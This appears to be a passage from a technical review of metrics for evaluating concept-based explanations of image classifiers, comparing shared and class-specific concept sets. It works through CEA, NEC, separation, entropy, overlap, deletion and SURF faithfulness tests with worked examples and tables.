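*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth et al., 2023) reports a similar test that didn't involve training a classifier. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a crow, which has black wings". The paper's method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the description with random words or characters, and it was about as accurate as using descriptions from a language model. The class name stays in each phrase, so the gain over using the name alone appears to come largely from averaging several phrases, not from what they describe. Neither experiment measures consistency, since a concept named "black wings" could respond to black wings every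 time and still be useless for accuracy.

An untrained network controls for the opposite problem, where concepts look meaningful even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. They scored each unit automatically by having a language model describe it and then testing whether that model could use the description to predict the unit's activations. The scores were similar to those for units from trained models, probably because a random network still gives similar inputs similar features, so an autoencoder can recover patterns already in the text.

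The same could happen with images. An untrained network preserves much information about colour and texture, and an autoencoder could turn this into a unit for yellow surfaces that activates mostly on school buses. Comparing the unit with random attribution maps wouldn't reveal this, because its own maps would follow the yellow areas. FaCT's comparison with plain channels doesn't address the problem either, since the concepts and the channels come from the same trained network. Training the autoencoder on a B-cos network with random weights, and scoring its concepts the same way, would show how much of the average of 0.37 depends on what the classifier has learned.

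## Measures of size, separation, coverage and importance

Besides consistency, researchers compare concept sets by how many concepts they contain, how far they separate the classes, how much of a human label their concepts cover, and whether the concepts ranked as important affect the prediction. These measures can also favour class-specific or shared sets, but they don't all favour the same kind.

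### Total size and concepts per class

A user can check 200 concepts more easily than 2,000, so Zhao and colleagues combine accuracy and size in one measure, *Concept-Efficient Accuracy* (CEA):

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β,  with k = ⌈log₂(number of classes)⌉

Here m is the number of concepts in the whole set, and β controls how much size matters. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.25. The half-brackets mean rounding up, so k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give every class a different combination of answers. For 200 classes, k is 8, because seven answers allow 128 combinations and eight allow 256.

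Suppose two models each classify 200 bird species with 70% accuracy, one using 2,000 concepts and the other 200. The CEA is 0.70/1.38, or 0.51, for the first model and 0.70/1.26, or 0.55, for the second (calculated here). The first model would need about 77% accuracy to match the second model's CEA.

This limits the CEA of class-specific sets, which need at least one concept per class. With 200 concepts for 200 species, even a perfect classifier reaches only 0.79. A CEA of 1 would require eight concepts that each apply to many species, and eight recognisable features of birds are unlikely to be enough to distinguish 200 species. The formula is also undefined for a dataset with two classes, where k is 1, because there is no logarithm to base 1.

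In practice, CEA can penalise a shared set more heavily than a class-specific one. DN-CBM uses the same number of shared concepts for every dataset, while VLG-CBM's class-specific set grows with the number of classes. From the datasets where the difference is easy to see, the table compares DN-CBM and VLG-CBM on those with the fewest and the most classes. The sizes for VLG-CBM were calculated for this report from its published accuracy and CEA.

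| Dataset | Model | Concepts | Accuracy | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | DN-CBM, shared | 8,192 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | VLG-CBM, class-specific | about 76 | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | DN-CBM, shared | 8,192 | 73.1% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | VLG-CBM, class-specific | about 4,300 | 65.7% | 47.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a 1.4-point difference in accuracy becomes a 12-point difference in CEA. On ImageNet, DN-CBM's set is only about twice as large, and its higher accuracy outweighs the penalty.

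CEA can also affect how many class-specific concepts a designer keeps. In PS-CBM, which shares only some of its concepts, accuracy levelled off at about two class-specific concepts per class, but CEA was highest with one and then declined.

Srivastava and colleagues measure size per class instead, with the *Number of Effective Concepts* (NEC):

NEC = (non-zero weights in the last layer) / (number of classes)

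The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts that can contribute to a class score. ANEC-5 is a model's accuracy at an NEC of 5, and ANEC-avg is its average accuracy over several NEC values. Controlling NEC is meant to limit leakage, since a model that can use hundreds of concepts for each class can recover class information even from random ones. De Santis and colleagues use a generalisation, the Number of Contributing Concepts, for the same purpose and to keep explanations short. Zhao and colleagues object that controlling NEC requires changes to training, whereas CEA can be calculated for a finished model.

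Schlinge's group reports *sparsity*, the share of last-layer weights that are close to zero. If each of m concepts has one weight per class, sparsity is 1 − NEC/m. The next table applies all three measures to two invented models with 200 species, five concepts per species and 70% accuracy.

| Measure | 1,000 class-specific concepts | 50 shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CEA (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
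| NEC (lower is better) | 5 | 5 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 99.5% | 90% |

The shared set scores better on CEA and the class-specific set on sparsity. Only NEC reflects that a user would see five concepts per species with either set.

The prototype networks that Schlinge and colleagues trained on birds show a similar pattern. ProtoPNet had 2,000 class-specific prototypes and PIP-Net had 858 shared ones in use, yet both had about 14 non-zero weights per species. This weight count is calculated here from their sparsity, assuming PIP-Net's figure covers all 2,048 of its channels. PIP-Net would score higher on CEA, at 0.55 to ProtoPNet's 0.51, partly because it was more accurate.

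However, NEC has its own bias, because a strict limit on it favours class detectors over shared concepts. A model with one detector for each species could classify every bird correctly with an NEC of 1, but each detector would explain its species only in terms of that species. A wing concept shared by 20 species can distinguish them only in combination with other concepts.

### Distance between classes

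Another common measure is the distance between prototypes of different classes. Schlinge and colleagues take it from earlier work by Chong Wang's group and calculate it as

separation = average of 1 − cos(p_i, p_j)

where p_i belongs to one class and p_j to another. They average over the pairs for each class, then over the classes. A large value is supposed to mean that the network represents the classes clearly.

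Suppose two species have almost identical wings, and their wing prototypes are (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so the distance between them is 0.04. If training moves the prototypes to right angles, the distance rises to 1. If the species share a single wing prototype, the distance is 0, the worst value in this example, even though a shared prototype describes the similarity best. The measure therefore gives better scores to class-specific sets by definition. It also resembles ProtoPNet's separation cost.

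A shared prototype has no class of its own, so Schlinge and colleagues adapted the measure. For every test picture, they take the five prototypes with the highest activation. A class's group contains every prototype that is in the top five for at least one of that class's pictures. They then compare each prototype in the group with every prototype outside it.

If sparrow pictures activate prototypes A and B, and warbler pictures activate A and C, the formula compares the sparrow's A and B only with C. It never compares A with itself, so sharing a prototype no longer automatically produces a zero. But a single picture is enough to add a prototype to a class's group. On NICO, ProtoPool has 50 prototypes for ten classes, with roughly 390 test pictures per class. If each of the 50 reaches the top five in at least one picture of a class, no prototypes are left outside that class's group and the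 formula divides by zero.

ProtoPool's distances were mostly even smaller than ProtoPNet's, though slightly larger on NICO. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that learning shared prototypes compressed the feature space further. They may be right, but we can't tell from low separation alone whether the network failed to distinguish two parts or correctly treated them as alike.

PIP-Net had the largest distances between features, although its classes share prototypes. Much of this is explained by its design, which assigns each patch mostly to one channel. Two patches showing similar wings might therefore have the vectors (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), with a distance of 0.98 (calculated here). ProtoPNet's features have no such constraint, so the comparison reflects how the networks encode patches as well as what they learned.

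Schlinge and colleagues also measure the *entropy* of each prototype's similarity scores. They divide the scores by the highest one, sort them into ten equal bins, and calculate

H = −Σ h_u log h_u

where h_u is the share of test pictures in bin u. They interpret low entropy as a sign that a prototype discriminates between classes. However, the formula contains no class labels, unlike the concept-label entropy described earlier. The table compares the two for invented prototypes on 200 equally common species, assuming that each prototype either fires at full strength or not at all.

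| Pictures on which the prototype fires | Entropy of scores | Concept-label entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures of one species | 0.03 | 0 |
| All pictures of 20 species | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| All pictures of 100 species | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Every picture | 0 | 5.30 |
| One picture in 200, chosen at random | 0.03 | up to 5.30 |

The entropy of scores favours a class-specific prototype over one shared by 20 or 100 species. But a prototype that fires at random can get the same value as a class-specific one, and a prototype that fires on everything gets the best value. The entropy also depends on the scale of the scores. Raising every similarity to a high power would push most of them into the lowest bin and reduce the entropy, without changing which pictures match the prototype best. This may partly explain PIP-Net's low entropy, because its scores lie between 0 and 1 and its training pushes them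 towards the extremes.

### Overlap with human labels

Wittenmayer and colleagues base their measures for CFM, their autoencoder for CLIP features, on regions that people have labelled in each picture. They get a concept's region by enlarging its activation map and keeping the strongest pixels that together hold 90% of the activation. The *overlap* between a concept and a label is the area both cover divided by the area at least one covers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions share no area.

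Their consistency score is

consistency = average over labels of [ max over concepts of (average overlap) ]

The inner average covers all pictures that contain the label, the concept or both. A picture with only one of them counts as 0. This is almost the reverse of the consistency score from Huang's group, which tests a prototype only on its own class.

Suppose the label "wing" appears in ten equally common classes. A concept that outlines the wing perfectly in one class and never fires elsewhere has an overlap of 1 in a tenth of the pictures and 0 in the rest, so it scores 0.1. A shared concept with an overlap of 0.6 in every picture scores 0.6. Adding nine more perfect concepts, one for each remaining class, would not raise the class-specific set's score, because only the best single concept counts for each label.

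*Locality*, another of the CFM measures, chooses the best concept separately for every picture:

locality = average over labels of [ average over pictures of (max over concepts of overlap) ]

This average includes only pictures that contain the label. The order of averaging and choosing reverses the ranking, as this calculation shows:

| Concept set | Consistency | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect wing concept, for one of the ten classes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
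| Ten perfect wing concepts, one for each class | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One shared wing concept with overlap 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Locality correctly gives the ten perfect concepts a high score, but it also favours larger sets, which are more likely to contain an unrelated concept that happens to cover the wing in a particular picture. On PartImageNet, CFM's locality rose slightly with the size of the set, from 43.9% with about 4,000 concepts to 44.6% with about 16,000. With the standard 8,000, locality was 44.3% and consistency only 15.3%. This gap may arise partly because some labels are spread over several specialised concepts, but choosing the best of thousands of concepts for every picture would produce part of it anyway.

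All the methods in the CFM comparison share their concepts across classes, but the bias could still matter if an autoencoder splits a general wing concept into units for particular species. CFM's training encourages the first units to capture broad content and later ones to add detail, so CFM may keep a general concept alongside the specialised ones.

A simple correction would be to let several concepts represent one label. A researcher could use one set of pictures to choose the ten wing concepts, then merge their regions and calculate the overlap on another set. In the example above, the merged concepts would score 1 on both measures. Reporting the number of merged concepts would show how much repetition the concept set needs to cover the label.

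Wittenmayer and colleagues also report *impurity*, the entropy of a concept's activation over the labelled regions of a picture:

impurity = −Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the activation that falls on label l, and the background counts as a label. A concept with 80% of its activation on the wing and 20% on the body has an impurity of 0.50, and one that stays on the wing has an impurity of 0. The final score is the average over the pictures where the concept is active, then over concepts. A concept that always stays on the wing scores 0 whether it is active for one class or ten, so impurity is closer to neutral between class-specific and shared concepts. But because the entropy is calculated separately for each picture, a concept that covers only the wing in one picture and only the tail in the next also scores 0.

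### Deleting the most important concepts

A concept set can be compact and match human labels but still misrepresent how the classifier reached its decision. Deletion tests check for this by removing concepts from a prediction in order of their estimated importance. If the estimates are good, the class score should fall quickly.

In the FaCT deletion test described earlier, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied every importance estimate to the same concepts in the same layer, so the results don't show whether FaCT's shared concepts are better than CRAFT's class-specific ones. A direct comparison would favour whichever set spreads a prediction over fewer concepts. Suppose one set splits a score of 12 equally among four concepts and the other among 24. Deleting two concepts leaves a score of 6 with the first set and 11 with the second, even if both explanations are exact. Plotting the score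 against the fraction of the total contribution removed, instead of the number of concepts removed, would avoid this bias.

Sharing also greatly increases the computation needed for some importance estimates. CRAFT's Sobol indices require roughly one pass through the network per concept for each sampling design (a round of random values). With 16 concepts and CRAFT's usual 32 designs, that is about 500 passes per picture. With 8,192 concepts it would be about 262,000, so the researchers used only four designs for FaCT.

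If sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of designs, using four instead of 32 makes it about 2.8 times as large (calculated here). The Sobol indices may therefore have done worse because the ranking was noisy, not because the method is unsuitable for shared concepts. Some of the computation in the last block was also avoidable, because at most 784 concepts can be active in a picture there and changing an inactive concept has no effect. Sampling only the active concepts with all 32 designs would take about 25,000 passes, compared with more than 32,000 for the researchers' four designs. The reduction would be smaller in earlier layers, where more concepts can be active.

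Removing FaCT's always-active units makes accuracy collapse, so an importance estimate that ranks them first will have a steep curve, even if it is poor at finding what distinguishes a bus from a car.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore repeated the test in the early layers of two networks without deleting these units. The sudden drop disappeared, but deletion based on FaCT's own contributions still lowered the score and the accuracy faster than deletion based on the other estimates. This is better evidence for the contributions than the original curves. Such units are less of a problem for a set whose concepts each apply to one class, so future comparisons of the two kinds of set should report curves with and without deleting these units.

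Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and can create features unlike those of any real picture, on which the network behaves unpredictably. A steep drop might then reflect the unusual features rather than the concept's importance. The objection applies to both kinds of concept set, and FaCT's always-active units clearly illustrate how it can arise.

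### Reproducing every class score

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which leaves the picture and its features unchanged. It tries to rebuild the network's class scores from the explanation alone:

estimated score of class c = Σ_k α_ck u_ck

Here u_ck is the amount of class c's concept k in the picture, and α_ck is the importance the explanation gives it. In a shared set, the amounts are the same for all classes. Kumar and Ahuja use a plain sum so that readers of the explanation can follow the calculation.

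They then measure, over all classes, the average error in the scores and the error in the resulting probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and the explanation gives them 0.60 and 0.40, both choose the same class, but the probability error is 0.30.

A check of the test used the real weights of a network's last layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced parts of it with random values. With random importances, the explanation still gave the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the pictures, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862, so agreement on the top class can hide serious errors elsewhere. An earlier test, which ignored the importances, still gave perfect results.

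The next table shows their results for seven methods on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects. Each method found five concepts per class. MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by a group of directions in feature space instead of a single direction.

| Method | Concepts | Same top class as the network | Average score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Shared | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |
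| HU-MCD | Class-specific | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| MCD | Class-specific | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| ICE | Class-specific | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | Class-specific | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | Shared | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | Class-specific | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |

Kumar and Ahuja attribute part of the error to class-specific extraction. Concepts extracted only from basketball pictures need not represent a volleyball picture well, but SURF uses them to estimate the volleyball picture's basketball score. With about 100 classes, roughly 99% of the scores for each picture come from concepts of other classes. Averaging over all classes therefore puts class-specific concept sets at a disadvantage.

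Whether this is fair depends on the explanation's purpose. A user who wants to know why a network chose volleyball over basketball needs reliable estimates of both scores. CRAFT's lists are meant to explain one class at a time, so an error in the other 100 scores may not matter to someone who only wants to know what supported that class. Reporting the error for the predicted class separately from the error for the other classes would serve both uses.

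The table also gives two reasons to doubt that sharing alone explains the autoencoder's lead. ConceptSHAP also shares its concepts, yet it rarely chose the network's top class. And CRAFT usually chose the right class, yet its errors are almost the same as the 3.17 and 0.883 of a completely random explanation in the earlier check. This pattern would arise if CRAFT's estimated scores were in roughly the right order but far too small. A Sobol index is a share of variation, not a weight in the units of the class score, so multiplying it by a concept's amount could easily have this effect. This explanation is an inference from the published figures, and rescaling CRAFT's importances on separate pictures would test it.

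The ranking also changes with the number of concepts. As Kumar and Ahuja increased this number, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, while CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved little or became worse. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although an earlier deletion test had favoured HU-MCD. Comparing methods at a single size, such as five concepts per class, can therefore mislead readers about which is better.

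The class-specific method MCD did better than the autoencoder, however, when Kumar and Ahuja explained a network that recognises facial attributes. Its average score error was 2.83, compared with 3.16 for the autoencoder, and it reproduced 96.6% of the attribute predictions, compared with 81.9%. One possible reason is that a single face has many attributes. Pictures used to find concepts for one attribute also show many of the others, so those concepts are less likely to be applied to unfamiliar pictures than concepts found only in pictures of basketball games.
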